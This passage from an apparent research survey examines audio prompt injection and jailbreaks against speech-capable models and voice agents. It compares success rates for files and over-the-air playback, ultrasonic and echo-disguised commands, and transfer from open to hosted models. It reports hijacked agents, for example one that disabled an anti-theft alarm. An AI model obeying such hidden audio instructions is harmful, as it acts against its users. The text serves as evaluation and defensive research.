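| Voice detection | Passes on only the stretches that seem to contain speech | Separate bursts of noise | Spoken commands, and sounds that overlap speech |
| Resampling | Can remove high frequencies | Alterations at those frequencies | Most speech |
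| Compression | Discards detail that listeners barely notice | Faint alterations | Spoken commands |

If a smart speaker is playing the podcast itself, its echo cancellation can remove much of the attack along with the rest of the programme, because the speaker has a copy of the sound to subtract. It has no such copy when the podcast plays on a radio across the kitchen.

Two products with the same model can process sound differently. OpenAI offers developers a noise filter that processes audio before it reaches voice detection and the model. According to OpenAI's *server events* reference, the filter has one mode for close microphones, such as those in headphones, and another for distant ones, such as those in conference rooms. It is off by default, so a researcher who sends files to the model without changing the settings will not test it. Microsoft's *voice live api reference* also includes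 settings for noise reduction and voice detection.

*GhostWord* (2026) shows how much the effect of voice detection can depend on the attack. It is about backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training and later sets off with a trigger in the audio. On the speech recogniser Whisper, voice detection cut the success rate of one kind of trigger from 99.5% to 2.5%. The rates for two other kinds fell only from 95.7% to 93.8% and from 90.8% to 89.1%, so testing only the first kind would have made the defence look much stronger than it was.

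Noise suppression can also introduce a weakness. Many suppressors are neural networks, and *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) describes how added noise can make them output damaged speech. These attacks need white-box access, and each is specific to one suppressor and one utterance, which makes them hard to use against a stranger's conversation.

Over-the-air tests often leave some of this processing out. *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (2026) used recordings made outdoors in Hollywood on a busy Friday evening, so the background noise was realistic. But the microphone was 18 inches (46 centimetres) directly in front of a studio loudspeaker, and the paper reports disabling all configurable processing on the device for one of its two recording set-ups. The test is therefore weak evidence of how an attack would work on a smart speaker across a living room.

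Liu and colleagues, whose benchmark of 11 models appeared earlier, also tested distance and direction. Their injections generally weakened with distance but remained effective across the distances they tried. Inaudible attacks weakened most, because they depend more on how strongly the sound arrives and how the microphone's hardware responds to it. In the direction test, the researchers played the user's speech and the injection as one mixed recording, so both came from the same place and beamforming could not have favoured the user. In a kitchen, a radio and its owner are usually in different places, so beamforming has more chance to help.

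### Compression and telephone lines

*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) gives unusually detailed figures for compression and resampling. Its attack, WhisperInject, alters a recording of a harmless question about the weather so that the model gives a harmful answer. The researchers had white-box access. After making the clips, they applied common audio transformations without adjusting the attack, then sent the transformed clips directly to three models. In the two noise tests, they set the signal-to-noise ratio within the file.

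| Change to the file | Phi-4-Multimodal | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 87.0% | 78.3% |
| AAC compression, 128 kbps | 56.5% | 65.2% | 69.6% |
| MP3 compression, 128 kbps | 69.6% | 26.1% | 34.8% |
| MP3 compression, 32 kbps | 43.5% | 21.7% | 30.4% |
| Resampling to 8 kHz | 43.5% | 13.0% | 17.4% |
| Added noise, ratio of 20 dB | 73.9% | 30.4% | 52.2% |
| Added noise, ratio of 10 dB | 65.2% | 34.8% | 26.1% |

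Each rate comes from 23 harmful requests, so a single request changes the rate by 4.3 percentage points and small differences mean little. The apparent benefit of mild noise on Phi-4 comes from a single request. The differences between MP3 and AAC on the Qwen models are much larger, so a tester who knows only that a product compresses audio cannot predict the effect on an attack.

Resampling to 8 kHz (8,000 samples a second) is most relevant to telephone agents. A digital signal can only represent frequencies below half its sampling rate. The original weather question had 16,000 samples a second, so it could contain frequencies up to 8,000 hertz, but the resampled version stops at 4,000. A traditional telephone line carries an even narrower range, roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz, and adds compression. OpenAI accepts both the standard telephone format, G.711, and audio at 24,000 samples a second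 as input for voice agents.

Resampling to 8 kHz reversed the order of the three models by attack success rate. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B had the highest rate with the original files and the lowest after resampling, while Phi-4 went from lowest to highest. A company that used the direct-to-model results to choose a model for its call centre would have picked Phi-4, the most vulnerable of the three at telephone bandwidth. The sample was small, however. After resampling, the attack worked on 10 of the 23 requests with Phi-4 and 3 with Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, so a larger test should confirm the reversal before anyone relies on it. The low rates on the Qwen models are also weak evidence of how they would withstand an adaptive attacker, who could prepare clips for the telephone band from the start. The line is even less of an obstacle to a caller who simply talks to the agent, because it is designed to carry speech.

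Internet calls compress and filter sound, suppress noise and lose some data. In *When Evil Calls*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022) measured these effects in five conferencing programs. Sound quality was stable on good connections but fell sharply below about 500 kilobits a second, so an attack might work one day and fail the next. They also tested eight earlier attack methods on a speech-to-text service through Zoom, without playing the audio aloud in a room. Six failed in all ten trials, one worked once and one worked every time.

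*Metamorph* was among the six attacks that failed, although it had worked in an office. Zoom may not be the only reason, because the test used a different recogniser from DeepSpeech, which *Metamorph* was designed to attack. Liu, Yu and colleagues then designed an attack to work through call software, and it succeeded in all ten attempts. Call processing can therefore stop attacks that were not designed for it and still offer little protection against an attacker who has studied it.

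### One file, several signal-to-noise ratios

Researchers often use a signal-to-noise ratio to show that an attack is hard to notice. The usual limit, described by Xie and colleagues, counts the attacker's alteration as the noise, so a high ratio means a faint attack. The ratio for the echo-disguised injections works the same way. The distance table above counts the attack as the signal, so a high ratio there means a strong attack. A figure of 20 decibels can therefore mean nearly opposite things, depending on which sound a study counts as the signal.

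Schönherr and colleagues applied the room's impulse response to both the original recording and the altered one before comparing them, because the room changes the sound before listeners hear it. The ratio of original to alteration averaged 7.6 decibels for one version of their attack and 3.2 for the version that best withstood reverberation. At 3.2 decibels, the alteration has nearly half the power of the original, so the extra robustness made the attack easier to hear.

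In *Room for Error*, Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have ignored acoustic factors that affect both detection and the attack itself. They combined real-world tests with a fast simulator and ran more than 8 million evaluations. On two speech recognisers, Whisper and wav2vec, taking acoustics into account raised the word error rate by up to 94.5% in relative terms, which would turn an error rate of 20% into 38.9%. That figure is a maximum, and it measures misrecognised words, not how often attacks cause harmful actions. But it suggests that tests using attacks that ignore acoustics can underestimate what a better-prepared attacker could do.

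Cullen and colleagues also propose a two-part signal-to-noise ratio. One part measures how stealthy the source is, and the other measures how strongly the attack affects the victim's system. The levels used earlier show why one number is not enough. Suppose a user calls across a room to a smart speaker, and the voice reaches its microphone at 60 decibels. The attacker can put a loudspeaker near the device or near the user. In both ratios below, the attack is the signal.

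| Position of the attacker's loudspeaker | At the microphone, relative to the user's voice | At the user's ears, relative to room noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m from the device, 4 m from the user | 5 dB | 2 dB |
| 4 m from the device, 0.5 m from the user | −13 dB | 20 dB |

If an attacker plays the same file at the same volume near the device or near the user, any ratio calculated on the file is identical in both cases. Near the device, the attack is louder than the user's voice at the microphone but barely above the room noise where the user is standing. Near the user, the attack is obvious to the user but weak at the microphone.

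Loudness is also only part of what makes a sound noticeable. *GhostPrefix* (2026) reports the ambient noise in offices, apartments and cars separately from the signal-to-noise ratio of its hostile sound, and includes a listening study. Listeners rated harmless recordings an average of 1.7 on a five-point scale of unusualness, which makes 1.7 a fairer baseline for a hostile sound than the bottom of the scale.

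## The same attacks as files and over the air

An ideal comparison would feed a set of attack clips to a model as files, play the same clips to it across a room, and count successes by the same rule both times. Few studies do all of this, but five recent ones come close enough to be useful. Their over-the-air success rates range from 0% to 100%.

### A clip that worked every time as a file

Sadasivan and colleagues used noise to make Qwen2-Audio output phrases such as "Hey Qwen", and tested the attack both as files and over the air. As files, their clips succeeded in all ten runs in each of 12 settings (three target phrases, two lengths and two loudness limits). For the over-the-air test, they played a four-second clip through a laptop's speaker, recorded it on an iPhone 15 and ran the recording through the model ten times.

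Played over the air, a clip made without allowing for playback and recording never worked, a partly prepared clip worked in seven runs, and a fully prepared clip worked in all ten. Unprepared and fully prepared clips had both scored 100% as files, so the file results didn't show that the unprepared kind would fail completely over the air.

The 100% success rate for the played clip may also overstate real-world risk. The phone only made a recording, which the researchers then gave to the model as a file, so the attack did not have to wake a device, get past a noise filter or compete with a user's voice. The 2025 version of the paper doesn't give the playback volume or the distance between laptop and phone, and the test would be much easier with the laptop right beside the phone than across a kitchen.

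Altering the audio also disrupted the attack more in the recording than in the original file. The table shows the results when Sadasivan and colleagues altered each before the model received it. Neural compression uses a trained network to encode a sound compactly and rebuild it.

| Change to the clip | Original file | Recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sample rate 20% lower or higher | 100% | 0% |
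| Noise reduction at three-quarters strength | 100% | 100% |
| Noise reduction at full strength | 70% | 0% |
| Neural compression, 24 kbps | 50% | 0% |
| Neural compression, 12 kbps or less | 0% | 0% |

Playback did not lower the attack's success rate, but it left the attack much less able to withstand further changes. The room explains less of the compression result, because compression also defeated most of the original files. An attacker who expects such changes could prepare for them, as the researchers had already done for shifts in timing. Instructing the model in writing to ignore background noise made no difference, and the played clip for "Hey Qwen" still worked every time.

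Their other attack, noise that garbles a user's speech, may have worked better over the air than as a file. They recorded 25 spoken sentences with the noise playing and generated four outputs from each. The average perplexity, their measure of how improbable the output was, was 14.1, compared with 10.3 in the file test at the same loudness limit. The increase may not be real, because results varied widely in both tests and random noise also did more damage when played over the air. Some increase is still plausible, since echo and background noise also help to garble speech.

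### Eight models at three distances

*AudioJailbreak* covers more models and gives the distances. In its main over-the-air test, the attacker waits until the user has finished a question, then plays a clip that makes the model reply with a fixed, rude refusal. The researchers had white-box access to all eight models. They tried each of 50 everyday questions ten times, and the clips worked nearly 100% of the time when given to the models as files.

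The room measured 10 by 4 metres and had an air conditioner, a ticking clock, traffic noise and the murmur of a conversation outside. Two smart speakers stood on opposite sides of an iPhone 15 Plus, one playing the question and the other playing the attack. The averages in the table cover all eight models.

| Distance | Share of tries that worked, average | Share of questions where any of ten tries worked, average | Share of tries, SALMONN | Share of tries, Qwen-Audio |
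|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 78% | 99% | 84% | 70% |
| 2 m | 60% | 81% | 68% | 40% |
| 3 m | 37% | 60% | 44% | 22% |

At 3 metres, 37% of tries succeeded, and 60% of questions had at least one success in ten tries. The gap would be much wider if the tries were independent. On LLaMA-Omni at 3 metres, 38% of tries worked, so ten independent tries would succeed at least once on 99% of questions, but the measured figure was 62%. On Qwen-Audio at 2 metres, both rates were 40%, which means that the attack on each question worked either all ten times or never. If a clip fails in such a room, an attacker would probably do better to move the loudspeaker than to replay the clip.

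The placement of the loudspeakers affected the success rate even at a fixed distance. At 1 metre, the attack on Qwen-Audio worked at least once for every question when the two loudspeakers stood on opposite sides of the phone, but for 70% of questions when they stood on the same side, 60 degrees apart. Clips made without allowing for echoes scored 0% in both positions, like the unprepared noise played from the laptop.

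For six of the eight models, the attack success rate per try fell by exactly 16 percentage points between 1 and 2 metres, and by exactly 24 more between 2 and 3. This is hard to explain, because separate measurements on different models would seldom agree so closely. Small differences between those six models should therefore carry little weight. The general decline with distance is easier to accept because it is expected from the acoustics.

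### Attacks made of intelligible speech

The attacks described so far depend on fine changes to a waveform. In *Sirens' Whisper*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead delivered whole spoken jailbreaks at frequencies near the upper limit of human hearing. Imperfections in an ordinary microphone turn such a signal back into intelligible speech on the recording.

The test used 50 harmful requests. An iPhone 14 Pro recorded each one from a loudspeaker 1 metre away in a quiet room, a cloud service transcribed the recording, and the target model received the transcript as text. One target was the commercial model Grok-4, but the test did not use Grok's own voice product. The main score is the share of requests that the model did not refuse, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

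Grok-4 failed to refuse 78% of the 50 requests at 1 metre and 76% at 4 metres, a difference of one request. With background noise or voices at 50 or 60 decibels, the rate stayed between 72% and 78%. Moving the loudspeaker 90 degrees to the side lowered it to 70%. The rate was 68% when a Redmi Note 12 phone recorded the audio, and 78% with either the iPhone or a separate microphone.

Distance hardly mattered here, whereas the success rate in *AudioJailbreak* fell by half between 1 and 3 metres. This is probably because the words came through. In the noise tests, only 2% to 4% of the words in the transcripts were wrong, so the model received almost the same text in a noisy room as in a quiet one. Most of the remaining failures were therefore probably refusals that had little to do with the room. Ling and colleagues had tailored the jailbreaks to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, and the score on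 that model was 93% when they typed the text and 96% when they played it.

They also tested two models that take audio directly, both at 1 metre. GLM-4-Voice failed to refuse 98% of the requests and Qwen-Omni-Turbo 58%. The tests at other distances covered only models that received a transcript, so the finding that Grok-4's results barely changed with distance may not apply to models that take audio directly.

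*Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (Qian and Li, 2026) suggests that even intelligible speech can lose some of its effect. The study used synthetic voices to deliver each request in six styles without changing the words. When the recordings were supplied as files, Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 4 of 95 requests in a neutral voice and 38 in a panicked one. At least one style worked for 44 requests (46%) on Qwen2-Audio and 15 on GPT-4o.

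Qian and Li then played clips from a smartphone at 1 metre in a quiet room. They still got harmful answers, but less often than with files. They give no figures because they did not have full trial counts, so their study supports only the direction of the difference, not its size.

Three people read 20 requests aloud while acting panicked, and 25 of their 60 recordings (42%) got harmful answers. The rate for the synthetic voice was similar, at 40%, so the effect does not seem to come from the synthesiser.

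The file test may understate how much the speaking styles differ in a room, because the researchers first set every clip to the same loudness. A shout reaches a microphone across a room much more strongly than a whisper does, so the gap between panicked speech (40% as a file) and whispering (29%) could be wider when real people speak.

### A loudspeaker at an angle and a commercial phone

Liu and colleagues, whose file tests covered 11 agents and ten types of injection, also measured how success over the air depends on the direction of the sound. They placed the source of the attack half a metre from a device, moved it around the device in steps of 15 degrees and repeated each configuration 20 times. The mean success rate was 69% with the source directly in front and 28% at 90 degrees, though some combinations of model and attack still reached about 50% at that angle.

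The physical test's 69% average cannot be compared with the file tests' average of 49.37% over all 11 agents and ten attacks, because the physical test used a different set of models, which the paper does not name. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that attacks work better over the air. The 69% is also unrelated to Gemini 3 Pro's file average of 69.10%.

The user's speech came from the same loudspeaker, so it weakened along with the injection. If only the injection came from the side, its success rate could be lower than 28%.

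Liu and colleagues also report individual outcomes for commands in a foreign language, played to three further unnamed models at 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres. The attack succeeded in 10 of the 12 cases. One model resisted it at 3 metres but not at 4 or 5, so a single failed attack doesn't show that a distance is safe.

The closest they came to an end-to-end test was with the Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial phone with a built-in agent. They recruited 20 volunteers from their own laboratory, aged 20 to 40 and with normal hearing. Each volunteer asked the phone to check the weather and plan a route while a loudspeaker played a hidden command, ten times for each of three families of attack. Inaudible commands led the phone to do what the attacker wanted about 60% of the time. The equipment included a signal generator, a power amplifier and an ultrasonic loudspeaker. The user had already opened a session,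 so the attack did not need to get past a wake word.

In a separate demonstration, an inaudible command made the phone share its live location and send the link by text message. The paper describes the office where this took place as noisy in one passage and quiet in another, so the demonstration doesn't show how noise affects the attack.

### The results side by side

The table gives rates per try where a study reports them. For Ling and colleagues, it gives the share of requests that the model did not refuse.

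| Study and target | Attacker's knowledge | Distance | Noise | What received the sound | Rate as a file | Rate when played |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadasivan and colleagues, Qwen2-Audio, unprepared clip | White-box | Not given | Not given | iPhone 15; recording passed on as a file | 100% | 0% |
| Sadasivan and colleagues, Qwen2-Audio, prepared clip | White-box | Not given | Not given | iPhone 15; recording passed on as a file | 100% | 100% |
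| *AudioJailbreak*, average of eight models | White-box | 1 m | Air conditioner, clock, traffic, voices | iPhone 15 Plus | Nearly 100% | 78% |
| *AudioJailbreak*, average of eight models | White-box | 3 m | Air conditioner, clock, traffic, voices | iPhone 15 Plus | Nearly 100% | 37% |
| Ling and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | White-box | 1 m | 36–38 dB | iPhone 14 Pro, then a transcription service | 93% (typed) | 96% |
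| Ling and colleagues, Grok-4 | Black-box | 4 m | Quiet room | iPhone 14 Pro, then a transcription service | None | 76% |
| Liu and colleagues, unnamed models | Black-box | 0.5 m | User's speech in the same recording | Device microphone | None for the same models | 69% in front, 28% at 90° |
| Liu and colleagues, Doubao phone | Black-box | Not given | Indoors and outdoors | The phone's own agent | None | About 60% (inaudible attacks) |
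| Qian and Li, Qwen2-Audio as file | Black-box | 1 m | Quiet room | Not given | 46% (any of six styles) | Lower, no figure |

Only the rows from Sadasivan and colleagues and *AudioJailbreak* give success rates for both sound files and sound played over the air on the same models, and in both cases the attacker had white-box access. A product's owner usually worries most about an outsider without such access. For that attacker, these studies report over-the-air rates but no matching file rates, so readers can't work out how much playing the sound in a room lowered the success rate.

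### What people noticed

A success rate for audio prompt injection means little without knowing what people heard. In the Doubao study, volunteers rarely noticed the inaudible commands. They often noticed the distorted, pulse-like ones, although these worked well on the phone. When commands were in an unfamiliar dialect, volunteers could usually tell that someone was speaking but didn't understand the command. Such a voice might alarm someone alone at home but not someone in a café.

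Ling and colleagues ran a stricter listening test with 32 people aged 21 to 63, who sat about 1 metre from a loudspeaker. Each person heard a background sound with and without the hidden signal, then said which of the two a third sample matched. Their accuracy ranged from 47.5% to 52.5% across five backgrounds, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Neither study included children, who can usually hear higher frequencies than adults. Liu and colleagues note that sensitivity to such sounds varies with age. A child at home could therefore hear a signal that no adult noticed in the laboratory.

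*AudioJailbreak* tested only undisguised clips over the air. In its online study, 30 people judged 83% of the undisguised jailbreak clips to be harmful, but they heard no instruction in 90% of the clips disguised as sound effects or music. The disguises reduced the attack's success only slightly when the researchers supplied the clips as files, but nobody has shown that the disguised clips also work across a room.

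People may also notice the result of an attack they could not hear. In the file tests by Liu and colleagues, the agents completed the user's own request 76% of the time without an attack and 25% with one. A user who asks for the weather and gets no forecast has reason to be suspicious. The agent may even announce what it has done. In one example, the user asked for a change to the air conditioning and the agent replied that the anti-theft alarm was now off. None of the listening studies measured how often users would catch an attack this way, or whether they would catch it soon enough to undo it.

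### Whether rankings survive

Ling and colleagues ran five jailbreak methods on Llama 3.1 8B both as typed text and as played sound, which allows a direct check on whether the methods rank the same in both forms. The table shows the share of requests the model did not refuse.

| Method | Typed | Played at 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues' own | 93% | 96% |
| GCG | 59% | 2% |
| AutoDAN | 54% | 30% |
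| IGCG | 17% | 0% |
| PAIR | 14% | 14% |

GCG drops from second place to fourth, and PAIR rises from last to third. GCG and IGCG add meaningless strings of text, and speech synthesis and transcription often get more than three-quarters of the words in them wrong. PAIR and AutoDAN use sentences that can be spoken aloud. Much of the loss therefore happens before and after the sound crosses the room, and a test with clean speech files might have revealed it.

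*AudioJailbreak* found a similar reversal on Qwen-Audio between attacks delivered as sound files and attacks played at 2 metres. A rival method called Abusing, which finely alters a waveform, succeeded on about as many requests as the researchers' own attack when delivered as a file, but on none when played. VoiceJailbreak, which tells the model a fictional story in plain speech, was the weakest method as a file, but it kept roughly the same success rate over the air and so outperformed Abusing there.

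The results from Liu and colleagues support the same conclusion, but less strongly. When the attacks were delivered as files, their main ultrasonic attack had an average success rate of 81.55% across the 11 agents, compared with 72.36% for foreign-language speech. The ultrasonic attack lost more with distance, and a modest extra loss could reverse the order because the gap is only 9 points. Its file rate may also be unreliable, because the attack depends on a microphone and a file test leaves that out.

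Rankings change less among attacks of the same kind. AutoDAN scored higher than PAIR on Llama 3.1 8B whether the researchers typed or played the prompts. The order of models can also stay the same. When Ling and colleagues used jailbreaks tailored to each of four open models, Gemma 3 4B had the lowest score, well below the other three, whether the prompts were typed (59%) or played (66%).

Two models can also score about the same in file tests but differ over the air. In *AudioJailbreak*, the attack worked on nearly every try against both SALMONN and Qwen-Audio when the audio was supplied as a file. When it was played from 3 metres away, it worked twice as often on SALMONN as on Qwen-Audio.

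On this evidence, a laboratory ranking of attacks deserves some trust when they all depend on intelligible speech, but very little when it mixes speech with finely altered waveforms or ultrasound.

### Why no conversion factor emerges

Published results don't support a single multiplier for converting a file rate into the rate in a room. The played rate divided by the file rate is 0 for the unprepared noise, 1 for the prepared noise, about 0.8 and 0.4 for *AudioJailbreak* at 1 and 3 metres, and slightly more than 1 for the spoken jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B. A file rate of 60% could therefore lead to an estimate of 0%, 22%, 47% or 60% in a room, depending on which result is used.

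Success rates measured on files leave out how much disturbance an attack can withstand, so a longer table would not give a better number. Suppose one attack works whenever it reaches the microphone at least as loud as the room noise, and another works only when it is at least 18 decibels louder than the noise. A file contains no room noise, so both score 100%. In a room where each arrives 10 decibels above the noise, the first still scores 100% and the second scores 0%. The altered clips from Sadasivan and colleagues show a similar effect in practice, since the file and the recording had equal success rates until a 20% change in sample rate made the rates differ.

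Even a factor for distance alone would not carry over from one model to another. In *AudioJailbreak*, with the same room, phone and attack method, the success rate per try at 3 metres was 52% of its 1-metre value on SALMONN and 31% on Qwen-Audio. The success rates also depend on the counting rule. For Qwen-Audio over the same distances, the share of questions with at least one success fell from 100% to 30%, while the share of successful tries fell from 70% to 22%.

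File success rates work better as upper bounds on over-the-air rates than as predictors of their level or ranking. In the matched tests of attacks that had to produce a particular output, no attack succeeded more often over the air than as a file. But the file rate was often at or near 100%, too high to be a useful bound, and the bound applies only to the attacks that the researchers tried.

A rate for typed text is a less reliable bound. With PAIR, Gemma 3 4B failed to refuse 48% of typed requests and 58% of played ones, although only 50 requests were played, so the gap amounts to about five requests. *AudioJailbreak* also reports that spoken harmful requests worked more often than typed ones on FunAudioLLM, a system that transcribes speech before its language model responds. The researchers suspect that errors from speech synthesis and transcription weaken the model's safety training. A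 company that has tested only the text version of its agent could therefore underestimate the risk from speech.

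## From open test models to commercial systems

Researchers built most of the finely tuned attacks in the previous sections on models whose parameters anyone can download. The parameters let them calculate how a tiny change at each point in a recording would affect the chance of a chosen output, and adjust the whole recording accordingly. An attacker without a commercial system's parameters can either send it many trial recordings and learn from its replies, or build the attack on an open model and hope it also works on the commercial one.

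Developing an attack by sending trial recordings to a commercial service can be expensive. In *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs*, a survey of attacks on automatic speech recognisers, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) noted that such methods needed hundreds of thousands of queries to make one clip, and that most services charged for each query. An attack built on an open model needs no queries to the service, so the attacker avoids these charges and the vendor has no suspicious traffic to notice beforehand.

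An attack developed on an open model tends to work better on a commercial product that closely resembles that model. The audio encoder, which turns sound into the numbers that the language model processes, matters most when the attack relies on finely tuned changes to the audio, because a different encoder may barely respond to them. The vendor's hidden instructions and tool descriptions can also interfere with the attack, and the vendor may have changed the model since releasing the open version.

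Of the differences between open test models and commercial systems, a different prompt may hinder an attack the least. When Chen and colleagues added a warning about audio prompt injection, with examples, to the prompt of the open model Voxtral-Mini, their attack's success rate fell by less than 7 percentage points for most of the behaviours they tested.

### AudioHijack on 13 open models

Chen and colleagues' attack, AudioHijack, is the injection disguised as natural echo from the first section. For each model and target response, they altered one 15-second clip using 100 user instructions, then tested it with 100 new ones. The ten target responses included a refusal to help, a false fact, a link to a malicious site and a promise to talk like a pirate. Across 13 models, there were 13,000 trials. Three language models judged whether each response showed the intended behaviour, and the average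 success rates for the five kinds of behaviour ranged from 84% to 94%.

A separate test measured how often the three models that can use tools made the tool calls the attacker wanted. The average success rate across the three ranged from 79% for listing the user's calendar and then emailing it to 96% for a web search. The paper's summary gives 79% to 96% as the range for all 13 models, but both figures are averages for these three.

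SpeechGPT was much harder to attack than the other models, with attack success rates of 15% to 42%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its small vocabulary of 1,000 audio units, which gives an attacker fewer ways to adjust the sound. Two other models that convert sound into units have more than 16,300 each. A high average success rate across a dozen models is therefore weak evidence about a product that processes audio differently.

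The attack also worked less often in longer recordings. On the small model Gemma-3n, altering a 15-second segment worked 97% of the time in a one-minute recording but 58% of the time in a ten-minute one. Altering 30 seconds of the longer recording raised the rate to 89%. An assistant that summarises whole meetings could therefore be harder to attack than tests on short clips suggest, unless the attacker controls more of the audio.

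### The hosted models

Chen and colleagues tested one hosted model from Microsoft and two from Mistral. They used clips made on the open Phi-4-Multimodal for Microsoft's model and clips made on the open Voxtral-Mini for both of Mistral's. For each behaviour, they chose 50 trials that had succeeded locally and sent the audio as files, without using a microphone. The table shows how often these trials also succeeded on the hosted models.

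| Intended behaviour | Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral Mini | Mistral Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse to help | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| State a false fact | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Give a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopt a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The first two hosted models belong to the same families as the open ones and are similar in size, and attack success rates on them range from 52% to 98%. Voxtral Small has the same audio encoder as Voxtral Mini but a much larger language model, with 24 billion parameters instead of 3 billion. Its rates range from 14% to 65%. The rate fell most for the malicious link, probably because one wrong character makes a link useless, while a refusal can be worded in many ways.

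The six behaviours rank in the same order on the two Mistral models, except that the top two swap places. The order on Microsoft's model is quite different, with adopting a persona ranking last rather than third as it does on both Mistral models. These results could help a company that uses a Mistral model decide which behaviours to worry about first, even though the levels differ, but a company that uses another vendor's model should not rely on the same order.

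Some of the loss may be due to chance rather than differences between the models. Chen and colleagues left the models' usual randomness on, so a trial that succeeded once could fail when repeated on the same model. Rerunning the 50 chosen trials locally would show how much of the loss came from this randomness.

### Correcting for the selected trials

The rates in the table apply only to trials that had already succeeded locally. To estimate the rate for all trials, let *s* be the share that succeed on the open model, *t* the share of those that also succeed on the hosted model, and *u* the share of local failures that succeed on the hosted model. The overall rate is then

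*st* + (1 − *s*)*u*.

Suppose the local rate is 90% and 41% of the successful trials transfer, as for tool misuse on Voxtral Small. If local failures never transfer, *u* is 0 and the overall rate is 0.90 × 0.41, or about 37%. If they transfer as often as the successes do, the overall rate is 41%. The correction is small here because only 10% of trials failed locally. It was far larger in the earlier example, where only 100 of 1,000 clips worked on the open model.

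The local results for Voxtral-Mini allow a closer estimate. Attacks on it succeeded 86% of the time on average across the five tool tests. At a 41% transfer rate, that gives an overall success rate of about 35% on Voxtral Small, if the chosen trials were spread evenly over those tests. The two-step calendar attack succeeded 59% of the time locally, so its overall rate would be about 24% if it transferred at the same rate.

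The corrected rate is the fairer estimate for an attacker who hides a clip in a podcast. This attacker can test clips on an open model and discard the bad ones, but can't choose what the listener will ask the assistant. Chen and colleagues selected trials that each combined a clip with a user's instruction, so their uncorrected rate reflects the selection of instructions as well as clips.

Fifty trials also leave considerable uncertainty. Even if the trials were independent, a measured rate of 41% would be consistent with true rates from about 28% to 55%. The real uncertainty is probably greater. The local tests used one clip for each model and target response, so the 50 trials for a behaviour may have involved only a few different clips.

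### What "real-world" covers

Chen and colleagues describe these hosted tests as real-world studies. The description is fair in that the models ran on the vendors' servers and the researchers could not see the prompt format used for the tool descriptions. A bank or car maker building an agent on such a service would start from the same hosted model.

However, the researchers supplied the tools and kept the randomness settings from their local tests, neither of which a real attacker could do. The user instructions came from existing datasets, and the malicious links and email addresses were harmless placeholders.

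They acknowledge that they did not test integrated platforms or devices and that transfer remains insufficient, especially between model families, so their results cover less than the phrase "real-world" suggests. In the earlier formula, *a* × *m* × *g*, the corrected hosted rate estimates *m* for this attack alone. It can come close to the end-to-end rate for an assistant that accepts uploaded files and acts without confirmation, but calculating that rate for a smart speaker also requires estimates of *a* and *g*.

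### The older finding that attacks do not transfer

In 2020, the transfer of attacks from one model to another looked like a minor threat. Abdullah and colleagues trained copies of the speech recogniser DeepSpeech on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting point of training. They altered 98 recordings so that one copy would transcribe them as phrases such as "open the door". The method produced 17,243 clips that worked on the copy they were made for, but none of them worked on another copy. A second method produced 239,968 clips, with the same result.

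Audio clips made to fool one copy of a model failed on other copies, even those trained with the same seed. Abdullah and colleagues attribute this to small random differences that graphics processors introduce during training, which can leave two copies with different weaknesses. Clips did transfer when the target phrase was the model's second-ranked transcription of the recording, but that phrase is almost identical to the original and so of little use to an attacker. In those cases, heavily distorted clips transferred 40% of the time and lightly distorted ones 6.5%.

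The researchers also noted a possible exception. An earlier attack had transferred from the open recogniser Kaldi to the Chinese company iFlytek's commercial one, but not to DeepSpeech. They suspected that iFlytek had fine-tuned Kaldi, or trained it further, instead of training a new model. Fine-tuning may leave many of a model's weaknesses in place.

That exception matters more now because many developers start from a public model. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested it in *TransferBreaker* by fine-tuning four public recognisers on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, then attacking the fine-tuned models with clips made using the original versions. The average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%, and they report that the weakness persisted after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech.

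In *Whispering Under the Eaves*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) garbled transcripts to protect callers from automated eavesdropping. Audio altered with the help of a local model defeated commercial recognisers from Google, Amazon, iFlytek and Alibaba more than 75% of the time. Their attack only garbled transcripts, which is easier than producing chosen words, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a hidden command would work.

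Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) provide the better evidence on chosen phrases in *Watch What You Pretrain For*. They studied recognisers that first learn from large amounts of speech without transcripts (self-supervised pre-training). They made 85 clips using two such models and tested the clips on 12 others. The results depended strongly on the target model's pre-training.

| Pre-training of the target model | Number of models | Share of the attacker's words produced |
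|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised, on data similar to the attacked models' | 6 | 50–81% |
| Self-supervised, on other or additional data | 2 | 20–22% |
| Not self-supervised | 4 | 6–8% |

These are shares of individual words, while Abdullah and colleagues counted only complete phrases. A clip that produced two words of a four-word command would score 50% in one study and count as a failure in the other. Scoring does not fully explain the difference in results, because in the 2020 tests the target phrase was not even among the second model's ten most likely transcripts.

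The older finding therefore still seems to hold for finely tuned attacks between models trained separately from scratch. It is no longer a safe assumption for a product built on a public model, or even for one whose model was merely trained on similar data.

### One encoder in many products

By the same reasoning, a shared audio encoder could be a weakness in many products at once. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* makes this case for encoders such as Whisper, which is public and which developers often combine with a private language model. In the December 2025 study, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper used only the parameters of Qwen2-Audio's Whisper encoder. For each target phrase, they designed one alteration that they could add to any recording to make the encoder's output resemble its output for the spoken phrase.

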